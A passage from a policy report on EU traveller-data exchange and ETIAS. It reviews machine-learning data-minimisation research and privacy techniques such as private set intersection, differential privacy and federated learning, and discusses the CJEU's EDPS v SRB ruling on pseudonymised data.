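A second draft followed in June. Statewatch reports that this draft raised the threshold to a "serious and genuine risk", allowed photographs only where necessary, and required a yearly review of storage periods. The US "strongly insists" that there be no further limits. Statewatch also credits the new draft with restricting Article 5 to national databases, but the article's April text already referred to "national information systems".

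On 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign and conclude the agreement. According to Cuomo, the proposed text keeps the higher threshold and the yearly review. Euractiv's *Données des voyageurs* (2026) reports that the Council had already sent the Commission back to negotiate once, and that some countries still had "important concerns". Left-wing and centrist members of the European Parliament called the US threat to end visa-free travel an unacceptable attack on European sovereignty and privacy.

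The Council must decide whether to sign, and Parliament must consent before the EU can conclude the agreement. The April draft would allow provisional application from the day of signature. Both approvals were still outstanding on 28 September, when the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026) appeared. Member states without a partnership would then have to negotiate their own agreements and connect their databases, so most are unlikely to have a working exchange by 31 December. In its note, the Council expects DHS to assess each country's compliance after that date, so the US could give more time to countries still negotiating.

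## Experiments in building and running models with less data

To help judge whether ETIAS needs to know an applicant's level of education, an authority could run the same screening with and without that answer and compare the results. Computer scientists have run tests of this kind since about 2020, using census forms, film ratings and bank records. Later work has improved on the early experiments, which used small models, but they still show how three methods work: asking for less detail, collecting fewer records, and deleting entries the model does not need.

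### Asking for less detail

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, started with a trained model and looked for the least detailed input data that would still produce the same predictions. Their method, input generalisation, drops some fields and replaces exact values in others with ranges or broader categories. It applies only to data that new people supply, so the model does not need retraining, but the existing training records remain unchanged.

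1. Run the model on a set of records and note each prediction.
2. Train a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce those predictions.
3. Collect the cut-off points in the tree. If it only ever tests whether someone is over 30 or over 50, three age ranges are enough.
4. Replace each record with a typical one from the same branch, run the original model again, and count how many predictions stay the same.
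5. If the result is better than required, remove the lowest level of questions from the tree, which merges some ranges. If it is worse, restore fields to full detail one at a time, starting with the one whose coarsening hides the least information for the accuracy it costs.

The IBM researchers tried this on four public datasets, including 48,842 US census records and 421,095 loans. In a third dataset, from a social survey, a neural network predicted how happy respondents' marriages were. Without changing any predictions, they could drop marital status and group the answers about general happiness into "very happy" and everything else. When they let 2% of the predictions change, they could also sort ages into 54 ranges and reduce race to two categories, white and everyone else.

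The network's predictions were correct only about 67% of the time before its data was coarsened, and the method preserves the incorrect predictions as well as the correct ones.

The ETIAS form already generalises occupation by asking only for a job group. Since the authorities need some fields in full for other checks, input generalisation is most useful for fields used only for profiling, such as education.

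*Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023) went further by letting the questions differ from person to person. It describes a method that stops the questions once further answers are unlikely to change the prediction. For example, a website might flag anyone who scores 10 points. If an applicant has 3 points after two questions, and the remaining questions can add at most 5, the website can stop there. The method loses no accuracy for simple scores like this one, and little for more complicated models. The paper leaves open whether some groups would have to disclose more than others. They probably would on a border form, because if nationality adds points, people of some nationalities will come close to the threshold more often and face more questions.

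### Stopping when the learning curve flattens

Training records need a different method. In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) used a model's learning curve to try to work out when to stop collecting them. The curve has three phases. At first the model has too little data to predict well, then more data steadily help, and finally the curve goes almost flat. They argue that further collection is hard to call "necessary" in the flat part.

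The procedure collects a small batch of data, trains the model on samples of different sizes, and fits a separate curve to each of the three phases. It stops when the slope shows that another entry would reduce the error by less than a set amount. Otherwise it collects another batch.

The researchers tested their stopping rule on film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from Google. In one test on the Google data, a rule given the whole learning curve in advance would have stopped after collecting 42% of the available ratings, and their rule stopped after 41%. A more common method, which fits one curve to all three phases, stopped only after 62% because it projected the steep middle phase forward. An authority that estimates its needs with the wrong curve could collect about 50% more data than it can use.

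The stopping point also depends on the threshold. For the larger set of film ratings, three different thresholds gave stopping points of 13%, 23% and 53% of the data. The curve can show where the gain falls below a given amount, but someone still has to decide what that amount should be.

An invented curve shows how difficult that decision can be:

error = 0.10 + 0.5 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of records, and an error of 0.10 means that one decision in ten is wrong.

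| Records | Error | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 1,050 |
| 100,000 | 0.1016 | 1,016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1005 | 1,005 |

Increasing the number of records from 10,000 to a million prevents 45 wrong decisions in every 10,000. Whether the extra records are worth using can therefore depend on how many cases the authority decides. An authority that decides 10 million cases a year would make 45,000 fewer mistakes, or one fewer for every 22 extra records. One that decides 100,000 cases a year would make 450 fewer, or one fewer for every 2,200 extra records.

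If "necessary" means only that data improve performance, all 990,000 extra files qualify, because this curve never becomes completely flat. Under the strict test, the authority would have to justify the last 900,000 separately, since the first 90,000 produce about three quarters of the gain. The last 900,000 prevent only about 11 more mistakes per 10,000 decisions, and the authority would have to show that it couldn't prevent those mistakes less intrusively, such as by having a second officer check borderline cases. Without that evidence, the last 900,000 files are not necessary under this test. Even with all the extra files, 1,005 mistakes per 10,000 decisions would remain, and 1,000 of those would persist however many more files of the same kind the authority collected.

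Whose data the authority collects also matters. Some algorithms choose the entries they expect to be most informative, which can reduce the total amount collected. But when Shanmugam and colleagues tested this approach, the algorithms took a large share of the data from a small number of users. The algorithms also worked less well when the initial data covered only some of the users. Shanmugam and colleagues recommend collecting data at random instead.

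### Deleting what the model can do without

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned minimisation into an optimisation problem, in which an algorithm deletes as much as it can without making the model much worse. In simplified notation:

minimise K(B), subject to L(B) − L(all) ≤ α

B is a grid with a row for each person and a column for each field, and it marks every entry as kept or deleted. K(B) is the number of entries kept. L(B) is the loss (a measure of error) of a model trained on those entries, and L(all) is the loss of a model trained on all entries. The researchers measure both losses on the complete dataset. α is the largest increase in loss they will accept.

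The grid treats each entry separately, so it can keep one person's income and delete another's. Just 10 people with five fields each produce more than a thousand trillion possible grids, which is too many to try. One approximate method, an evolutionary algorithm, starts with random grids, changes a few entries, combines pairs of grids, trains a model on each result, and keeps the best grids for the next round.

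On records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, this algorithm kept only 18.75% of the data with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop.

The algorithm was then run five times, keeping a quarter of the bank data each time. No two runs shared more than about 26% of their kept entries, which is close to what random selection would produce. The model needed a certain amount of data, but hardly any particular entry was indispensable. This is a problem for a legal test of whether a given person's data are necessary, because an authority may need some applicants' occupations without being able to say why it needs a particular applicant's.

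The method also requires the complete dataset at the start. An authority could use it to decide what to delete, or what to leave off next year's form, but only after collecting everything from an initial group. A pilot with volunteers or a small random sample would limit this initial collection.

### Where each method takes effect

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort the methods by what they do to the data.

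| Type | Effect | Possible border use | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Fewer people's records | Train on 10,000 old applications instead of a million | Full details of the people kept |
| Vertical | Less information about each person, by dropping, coarsening or altering values | Ask for a job group instead of a job title | Combinations of details that may identify someone |
| Transformative | Data in a form people cannot read directly | Turn an application into a string of numbers before sharing it | Whatever someone can work out from the new form |

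Data can be minimised before or after they leave the person. If a form asks only coarse questions, the authority never learns the exact answers. The deletion method of Ganesh and colleagues is applied after collection, so it may limit the damage if someone steals the file, but it doesn't protect people from the authority that collected the data. This difference matters a lot to travellers who worry mainly about what the state knows.

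*SoK* also separates six kinds of attacker by what they can reach: the raw or processed training data, the raw or processed data of new people, the stored files, or the finished model. A method may stop one kind but not another. Neither usefulness nor privacy has a standard measure, so two methods that are each reported to balance them well may not be comparable.

### A smaller file can still identify people

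The flight number, date and seat number in a booking together identify one passenger. Even if an authority deleted the rest of the record, anyone who knew where that passenger sat could still find it.

Ganesh and colleagues measured this problem on 1,797 images of handwritten digits by giving an attacker the original images and having it look for the matching ones in the reduced dataset. A score of 1 meant the attacker always ranked the right image first, and with about 80% of the data removed, the score was still close to 1 for most of the algorithms. Dropping whole fields did little to prevent matching on any of the datasets, because the remaining fields could still be unique to one person. Deleting whole records at random worked better, because an attacker cannot match a deleted record.

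Attackers can also fill in missing values from the links between fields. Deleting a traveller's nationality, for example, achieves very little if the file still contains their home city and the country that issued their passport.

The marriage survey shows the same gap between loss of detail and disclosure risk, but here a small further loss made people much harder to single out because it merged the categories that set them apart. The original answers of the 2,446 people in the final test formed 2,085 different combinations. The version that changed no predictions still had 2,054, but the one that allowed 2% to change had only 222. Goldsteen and colleagues report that their disclosure risk score fell from 0.788 to 0.771 and then to 0.047. (The formula they print would give 0.85, 0.84 and 0.09 for these counts, but the pattern is the same.) Between the last two versions, their measure of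 the information lost through coarsening rose only from 0.175 to 0.190.

The obvious remedy is to make the algorithm account for privacy. When Ganesh and colleagues changed their algorithm to favour deleting fields with many different values, the matching score for the digits fell by more than half at the same accuracy. They saw no similar benefit on an employment dataset, which they attribute to poor tuning.

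*From Principle to Practice* (2023) tested coarsened data against several kinds of attack. Even an attacker who knew every other detail about a person had noticeably more trouble working out the one coarsened value. The tests also covered attackers who obtain the same data coarsened in two different ways, which could happen when two border systems use different categories. If one system records a traveller's age as 20 to 29 and the other as 25 to 34, someone with both files knows the traveller is between 25 and 29.

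Later work measures privacy as a separate result. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) blurred faces, removed backgrounds and skipped frames in surveillance videos. They then tested how well one model could detect unusual events and another could infer private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They discarded every setting that another setting matched or beat on all measures. One of several ways they offer to choose among the rest is to set a limit on privacy leakage, then take the setting that detects the most. That order would suit a border authority, because a small gain in detection could not justify exceeding the limit. But as Staab and colleagues warn, a test with one attacker shows only the least that a file can reveal, since a better attacker may learn more.

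### Would the results hold at a border?

None of these experiments used border or travel records. Staab and colleagues list the datasets commonly used for data minimisation and related methods, none of which are border or travel data. Studies aimed directly at minimisation have used almost entirely tables, such as census forms, and ratings. There appears to be no published test of these methods on travellers.

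Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is meaningless when the people sought are very rare. If 100 of 10 million travellers are terrorists, a program that flags nobody is right about 99.999% of travellers. An authority that accepted a 2% loss of accuracy could therefore delete every data field and still meet its standard. It would instead have to count how many terrorists the system finds for a fixed number of flags.

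For terrorism, an experiment may include too few known cases to show either that a field is needed or that the authority can do without it. Suppose that adding occupation changes the result for four of the 100 known terrorists, so that the system finds three it had missed and misses one it had found. Four tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven five times in eight, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Since the authority has to justify collecting the data, that uncertainty should count against collecting them.

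Overstaying is much easier to study. If 2% of the same travellers overstay, there are 200,000 cases, and a sample of them would be enough to detect fairly small differences.

The experiments also used records whose outcomes were all known, such as whether a customer accepted the bank's offer. Border authorities usually learn the outcome only for people they check. If customs officers searched only passengers who paid in cash, and found drugs on 5% of them, the records would show no smugglers among passengers who paid by card. A model trained on these records would rely heavily on the payment field and perform far worse in a test without it. But card payers might carry drugs just as often. The field would look necessary because officers had used it to decide whom to search.

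When Greece reopened to tourists in July 2020, it had to choose which travellers to test for COVID-19. Travellers filled in a form about where they were coming from and where they had recently stayed, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). An algorithm used criteria such as infection levels in those places to select some travellers for a test on arrival, and the others entered without one. Test results from the selected group cannot by themselves show how many of the others were infected.

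Checking some people at random fills this gap. If one passenger in 1,000 carries drugs, 10,000 random searches should find about ten smugglers, which is enough for a rough estimate. But officers would have to search thousands of people they have no reason to suspect. For a target as rare as one in 100,000, the same number of searches would probably find nobody. Overstaying is again easier, because the Entry/Exit System should show whether each admitted visitor left on time, whether or not they were flagged.

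People also change their behaviour, whereas the handwritten digits stayed the same throughout the experiment. A smuggler who learns that cash attracts attention can pay by card. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that the data used to test a model may need updating as conditions change. A border authority should therefore train a model on earlier months and test it on later ones. If including two-year-old bookings makes predictions about this year's smugglers less accurate, the authority has no reason to keep them.

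A good average can hide serious harm to a small group. If 2% of applicants come from one country, a simplified model could change its answer for all of them and still give the same answer as the original model for 98% of applicants. In the experiments with ratings, however, predictions became worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more data. Ganesh and colleagues add that minimisation tends to delete entries that resemble the majority, which leaves people in minorities more exposed. Coarse categories can also hide harm, because an auditor who sees only "white" and "everyone else" cannot tell how the marriage model treated Black respondents.

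### What an authority would have to publish

To show that it needs a field, an authority should publish:

1. The outcome it wants to predict, separately for each purpose, and the smallest improvement that would justify the field. It should set both before the test, because different measures of performance often disagree, as Biega and Finck point out, and an authority could otherwise choose the most flattering one.
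2. How many targets the system finds, and how many other people it flags, with the field, without it, and with a coarser version.
3. How many known targets the figures rest on, and how the authority found them, including any random checks.
4. The results for a later period and for each group that is large enough to measure.
5. How many people have a unique combination of answers with and without the field.
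6. The result of asking only people whom the other fields already single out.

Here is an invented example for ETIAS. A million people apply, 20,000 of them would overstay, and officers have time to review 50,000 applications.

| Who answers the questions | Overstayers flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives job group and education | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| Everyone gives job group only | 7,900 | 42,100 |
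| Everyone gives education only | 7,850 | 42,150 |
| Nobody gives either | 6,800 | 43,200 |
| The 100,000 applicants who look riskiest on other fields give both | 7,900 | 42,100 |

Job group and education contain much of the same information, so testing one field at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Dropping both would mean missing another 1,200 overstayers. On these figures, the authority could justify asking one of the two questions, but not both. It would also struggle to justify asking every applicant, because asking a tenth of them finds all but 100 of the same overstayers.

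The authority should build a new model, or write new indicators, for each row. Blanking out a field in the old system may make that field seem more important than it is, because a new model could learn to rely on the remaining fields. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) points out that models may use unimportant inputs as shortcuts, and describes a way to edit a trained model so that it works with fewer inputs.

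Outside auditors can do part of this work without seeing how the model works inside. Shanmugam and colleagues describe a method that replaces a field's values with estimates and checks whether the model still predicts well enough.

Publishing the totals in the table would do little to help smugglers and terrorists, though governments may object that it would. The ETIAS Regulation already lists the attributes that indicators may use, and knowing that the job group field helps to find 1,100 more overstayers does not reveal which jobs the indicators target. Results for small groups could reveal more, so the authority might show those only to a supervisor such as the EDPS.

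A supervisor would not need the whole database to measure differences between groups. *Access Denied* (2025) found that auditors could measure them just as well with fewer records and fields, provided the sample was reasonably large and included the important fields. Artificial records, which a program generates to resemble real ones, were not an adequate substitute because they consistently hid the differences. A supervisor should therefore insist on a small sample of real applications, even if the authority offers a large artificial one.

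## Encrypted matching, distributed training and noisy statistics

Under the PNR Directive, police checking a flight for two wanted people also receive the names of the other 198 passengers, which they do not need to read. They receive them because the easiest way to compare two lists is for one side to give its list to the other. Cryptographic methods can compare the lists without either side handing its list over, and other methods let authorities train a shared model or publish totals while revealing less about each person. These techniques mostly limit who can read travellers' data, so an authority that wants to ask travellers for less information would generally still have to cut its model's inputs.

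### A watchlist check between an airline and a police unit

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of an airline with a passenger list and a security agency with a list of suspected terrorists. In another hypothetical case, a flight from Istanbul to Madrid carries 200 passengers, and the Spanish police have a list of 100,000 people, two of whom are on board. Both sides record each person's surname, first name and date of birth in an agreed format.

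A common version borrows its mathematics from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method from 1976 by which two computers agree on a secret over an open line. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) uses a one-sided form, in which only one party learns the result. For the flight to Madrid, it would work like this:

1. Both sides run their entries through the same hash function, which turns each entry into a number, h, that looks random.
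2. The airline raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, keeps the remainder after division by a large prime, and sends the results to the police in random order.
3. The police do the same to their own numbers with a different secret power, b, and send the results to the airline.
4. The airline raises the police numbers to the power a and returns them in the same order.
5. The police raise the airline's numbers to the power b and look for numbers that appear in both sets.

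The last step works because the order of the two powers makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

In a toy version, the prime is 23, the airline's secret a is 3, the police's secret b is 5, and a wanted man's entry becomes the number 2. The airline sends 8, which the police turn into 16. The police send 9, which the airline also turns into 16, so the two entries match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret.

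Hashing alone would be much weaker, because both sides know the hash function. An airline employee checking whether a certain man was on the police list could hash his name with each of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century and look for a match. The secret powers prevent this guessing.

*Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) describes two variants of PSI, one that also delivers the data attached to each match and one that reveals only the number of matches. The table compares them with simply sending a list.

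| Method | What the police learn | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|
| Airline sends its records | All 200 passengers and their bookings | Nothing about the police list |
| Police send their list | Whatever the airline reports back | All 100,000 names |
| PSI | The two matches and the number of passengers | The length of the police list |
| PSI with attached data | The same, plus the two bookings | The length of the police list |
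| PSI that only counts | That there are two matches | The length of the police list |

The airline may of course work out who matched when officers meet the plane.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. If a processor can do 10,000 of these calculations a second, the whole check takes about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the police list.

The greater weakness is that PSI does not check whether a name should be on the list. The police could add every adult in Madrid and learn which of them were flying, and the airline would notice only that the list had grown. A legal limit on the list's length would help, as would having a supervisor certify the entries beforehand.

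PSI also does only part of a passenger information unit's work. Checking passengers against risk criteria requires booking details, such as how a passenger paid, and PSI leaves those with the airline. The unit would have no record of the other 198 passengers to search months later. This is the main benefit for those passengers, but investigators would regard it as a serious loss.

Authorities that compare three lists in pairs learn more than they need to. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) gives the example of a US security agency that wants to know which of its suspects entered the country on a certain airline. If the agency compares its list first with the airline's and then with the border agency's, it also learns which suspects flew with the airline but never landed in the United States. A method designed for three lists would reveal only the people on all three.

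The EU's financial intelligence units, national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, already use something similar to PSI to compare their lists through a network called FIU.net. Its matching tool turns each list into coded and deliberately imprecise entries, and a hit leads to an ordinary request for details. Data protection law still applied to the network despite the coding. In December 2019 the EDPS prohibited Europol from running it because many people in the banks' reports were not suspects and Europol had no power to process their data.

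### Names with more than one spelling

Basic PSI finds only exact matches. If the police list has "Yusuf" and the booking has "Yousuf", the two hashes are unrelated numbers, and the encrypted check misses a man whom an officer reading both lists would probably spot. Arabic, Russian and Chinese names can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and passengers make typing errors when they book.

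Matching on passport numbers avoids the spelling problem, but it misses people who have changed their passport and works only if the airline has checked the number. The police could also enter every likely spelling of each name, but this would make the list longer and produce more accidental matches.

Another remedy is similarity hashing, which tends to give similar names the same code. The software splits each name into pairs of letters. "Yusuf" becomes YU, US, SU and UF, while "Yousuf" becomes YO, OU, US, SU and UF. The names share three of their six different pairs, so their similarity is one half. The software then picks one pair from each name, using a rule that makes the chance of picking the same pair equal to that similarity.

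If each code combines two picks, the names have a one in four chance of producing the same code. With ten such codes, the chance that at least one matches is about 94%. PSI can then check the codes for exact matches.

But less similar names sometimes match too. Two names with a similarity of only one tenth have about a 10% chance of sharing a code. The check for the Madrid flight compares 200 passengers with 100,000 listed people, which makes 20 million pairs. If just 1% of those pairs had a similarity of one tenth, the software would wrongly match about 19,000 of them. Requiring the same date of birth as well would leave about one wrong match, but would miss anyone whose date of birth was wrong on either list.

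False matches also undo some of the privacy that encrypted matching provides. The police cannot dismiss a near match without seeing the passenger's details, so the airline has to reveal an innocent person's record. A looser matching rule catches more wanted people whose names are misspelled, but it also exposes more innocent passengers.

### Calculating with data nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. A visa authority could encrypt an applicant's details and send them to a cloud company, which would add up the risk points without learning the details or the total. The authority would then decrypt the total.

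This protects the applicant from the cloud company, but the authority holds the key and can still read everything. If only the applicant held the key, the authority could not read the result. A separate body could hold the key and decrypt only the final flag, but applicants would then have to trust it not to collude with the authority.

Under the planned exchange of traveller data, the same method could in principle let US officers search a Portuguese database without Portugal learning whose name they had looked up. But Portugal could not then refuse improper queries, because it could not read them.

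Homomorphic encryption requires a lot of computation. According to Staab and colleagues, researchers have used it to run models, but training on encrypted data still works only for simple ones, such as logistic regression and shallow neural networks. They judge these methods not yet practical for many large applications. Removing input fields noticeably reduces the computation, which gives an authority a practical reason to minimise data before encrypting them.

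Secure multi-party computation splits a computation among several parties, none of which sees the others' data. Suppose Spain, France and Italy want to know the total number of visitors from one group who overstayed in the three countries, without disclosing their own figures. Each country splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two countries.

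| Country | Its secret count | Number held by Spain | Number held by France | Number held by Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 40 | 312 | −150 | −122 |
| France | 25 | −80 | 60 | 45 |
| Italy | 15 | 200 | −310 | 125 |
| Total | 80 | 432 | −400 | 48 |

Each country publishes only the total of its column. The three totals add up to 80, the correct answer, and the messages alone do not reveal how many people overstayed in Spain.

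France and Italy can still find out by cooperating, since 80 minus their own counts leaves 40. No encryption can prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts. With more parties, more of them would have to collude. The computers also have to exchange many messages, and Staab and colleagues point out that the parties must participate actively throughout the calculation.

Secure computation may be most useful at borders for building risk indicators. It could link ETIAS applications to border crossings and release only overstay totals for each job group, so that no analyst would see a named person's job next to their travel history. Estonia's tax and customs board has evaluated a comparable prototype that searched for VAT fraud by comparing companies' transactions without revealing them.

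### Training one model in several countries

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. If the Netherlands, France and Spain wanted to predict visa overstays together, a coordinator would send each country the same starting model. Each country would train it on its own records and send back the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator would average the changes, send out the updated model, and repeat until the model stopped improving.

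The visa files never leave the country, but the model updates sent to the coordinator can reveal their contents. Staab and colleagues cite attacks in which a curious coordinator extracted complete training examples from a single update. The usual defence combines secure computation, which hides each country's update inside the average, with random noise, which limits what the average reveals. Without these protections, applicants have to trust the coordinator almost as much as if it held their files.

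Federated learning replaces a central database but does not reduce the need for old records, because each country still needs a history of applicants and outcomes. It also spreads prejudice between countries as effectively as pooling the records does. If one country's officers had refused too many people of some nationality and the model learned to predict refusals, the other countries would receive a model with that bias without seeing the files that might explain it.

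### Noise in overstay statistics

Totals can reveal information about individuals even when nobody colludes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft, gives the example of a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and the five of them on its product team €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. A border authority that published overstay totals for overlapping groups could reveal one traveller's record in the same way.

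Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. In its simplest form, the method compares two databases, X and X′, that differ in one person's record, and requires that

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O]

A is the procedure that produces the statistic, and O is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) protect people better but require more noise. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including a traveller's record can make any published result at most 1.65 times as likely as it would have been without it.

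The amount of noise also depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person can change the statistic. Each traveller adds at most one to a count of overstayers, so the sensitivity is 1. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε = √2 × 1 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8 people

The table applies this to two groups whose total size is public. For comparison, it also shows how much the true number of overstayers would vary by chance from year to year.

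| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Overstayers | 40 of 2,000 | 3 of 50 |
| Actual rate | 2% | 6% |
| Published rate if the noise is 2.8 people either way | 1.9% to 2.1% | 0.4% to 11.6% |
| Ordinary chance variation (standard deviation) | 6.3 people | 1.7 people |
| Chance variation and noise together | 6.9 people | 3.3 people |

The noise adds only about a tenth to the existing uncertainty for the large group, but nearly doubles it for the small group. The small group's published count has about a one in nine chance of being zero or less, and the same chance of being at least twice the true number.

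The noise hides little useful evidence about the small group, because the original warning was already weak. If everyone in the group had an ordinary 2% risk of overstaying, three or more of the 50 would still overstay about 8% of the time. Among 500 such groups, about 39 would have a rate at least three times the average by chance. An authority should therefore not base an indicator on 50 people, with or without differential privacy. The Dutch foreign ministry's minimum of 200 applications for a visa profile is better, though still low for rare outcomes.

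If a group of 50 is a real smuggling ring, police should have evidence about its members, such as shared phone numbers or payments, and can put those people on a list. A profile would also flag everyone else who shared the ring's age, nationality and home town.

The protection weakens each time the authority publishes. If one ETIAS application contributed to new statistics every six months for three years, each time with an ε of 0.5, the combined ε could reach 3. The factor would then rise from 1.65 to about 20. The authority needs to set a limit on the total ε in advance and stop publishing from those records once it reaches it.

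In the usual arrangement, the authority holds all the exact data and adds noise only to what it releases. An official in the Central Unit could read the true count of three and write the indicator anyway, unless the rules allowed analysts to see only the noisy figures. Travellers could instead add noise to their own answers before sending them, but Staab and colleagues report that this usually makes results much worse. Adding noise this way would also make no sense for individual decisions, since an officer might refuse someone because of a randomly altered answer.

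Differential privacy can increase the demand for data. Staab and colleagues point out that a model trained with noise needs more records to reach the same accuracy. Stronger protection against people who study the model can therefore mean collecting more data from travellers.

The US Census Bureau published results of its 2020 census using differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. Overstay statistics are similar in that they describe groups and do not need to be exact to the last person. Noise is less suitable for list matching, because police at an airport want to single out the wanted person and a randomly altered answer could send them to the wrong passenger. *DP-PSI* (2022) adds noise to set intersection because a match can itself single someone out, and its method can handle billions of entries. The technique would suit a study of how much two databases overlap.

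### Codes and artificial travellers

Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, is far simpler. It lets an analyst follow one traveller through several trips without knowing who they are. It costs little and protects against some data thefts and casual browsing by staff. But everyone has to trust whoever holds the table that links codes to names, and a rare combination of flights may identify a traveller even without the table.

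Authorities can also argue that pseudonymisation justifies keeping data longer, although the CJEU did not accept masking as a reason to store every passenger's record for five years.

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. A developer could use synthetic applications to test whether the ETIAS software handles a missing passport number, without needing a real traveller's file.

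Artificial records are less reliable for finding rare people. A generator trained on 100 known terrorists may copy their records too closely, which exposes them, or make them indistinguishable from ordinary travellers, which makes the data useless for the task. Staab and colleagues warn that memorisation gets worse when the training set is small, and that artificial records carry no formal privacy guarantee unless the developer adds differential privacy. Training the generator also requires collecting real records first.

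### What each technique reduces

Demand for data grows along five lines: more fields, more people, longer retention, recorded outcomes and linked databases. The techniques help most with links.

| Technique | Effect on the five lines | Whom travellers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Fewer linked records; no need to retain people who don't match | Whoever compiles the list |
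| Homomorphic encryption | Links and outside computing expose less; the other lines stay the same | The key holder |
| Secure multi-party computation | Links and outcomes can yield totals without a shared file | Enough of the parties not to collude |
| Federated learning | No central database; history and outcomes remain | The coordinator, unless other methods hide the updates |
| Differential privacy | Old records can give way to safer totals; training may need more people | Usually the authority that holds the exact data |
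| Pseudonymisation | None directly; staff see less | Whoever holds the table of codes |
| Synthetic data | Fewer retained copies for testing; the original collection remains | Whoever trains the generator |

None of these techniques removes a question from the application form or corrects a wrong flag. If a program wrongly flags 100,000 of 10 million travellers, an encrypted version will wrongly flag the same 100,000. An indicator aimed at young farm workers from one town is just as unfair when the computer cannot read their names, and adding noise to the statistics may make an unfair result harder to detect in a small group. All 200 passengers on the Madrid flight still go through the check, even though the police can read only two of the names.

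### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the CJEU considered whether pseudonymised data can fall outside data protection law. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments after the Spanish bank collapsed in 2017. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told the people concerned that Deloitte would receive their data.

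The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the content or purpose of each comment to establish that. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the original controller can identify them when it collects the data, so the SRB had to tell them about Deloitte, the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

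Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the ruling as making personal data a relative concept. The Court was interpreting Regulation 2018/1725, which also governs Frontex. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the ruling applies equally to the GDPR because the definitions are essentially identical.

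The ruling changes less for border work than it might seem to. The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows different treatment. A watchlist match distinguishes a traveller in this way, so the two matches on the Madrid flight are personal data.

The other 198 entries are a harder case because the police have only coded numbers and lack the airline's secret power. But the EDPB counts decryption by another party as a possible means of identification, and treats a legal right to obtain the missing information as a means an authority is reasonably likely to use. Police who can order the airline to hand over its passenger list would therefore probably hold personal data on all 200 people. Saying that they had no interest in the other 198 would not help them, because the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation.

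Operations on encrypted personal data also count as processing under the GDPR, whose definition covers almost any operation on personal data, including combining them, and makes no exception for encryption. Under the EDPB's draft, a cloud company that calculates risk scores for a visa authority has to treat the encrypted files as personal data if the authority can identify the applicants. The GDPR might not apply to an independent university that received coded files for its own research and had no realistic way to identify anyone. It would still apply to the authority, and anonymising the files would itself need a legal basis.

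The draft calls encryption reversible "by its very nature" and asks organisations to consider whether someone could break it. This matters for any copies they keep, because a large enough quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman method. The airline and the police should therefore delete the exchanged numbers after each check. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final text may differ.

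Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to consider the state of the art and the cost, so a national ETIAS unit that planned to share applicants' files for statistics would have to consider whether secure computation could produce the same totals. It could reject a method that was too slow or too unreliable, but it should be able to show that it had considered it. Article 20 of the Law Enforcement Directive places a similar duty on the police.

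Neither duty can override the PNR Directive, which requires airlines to send the actual records. The legislature would have to change that rule before a passenger information unit could switch to PSI. Strict necessity is a reason for the legislature to compare PSI with sending records for list matching when it next reviews the Directive.

### The proposal to change the definition of personal data

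In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a relative test for personal data to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under this test, according to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the individual by means it was reasonably likely to use. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

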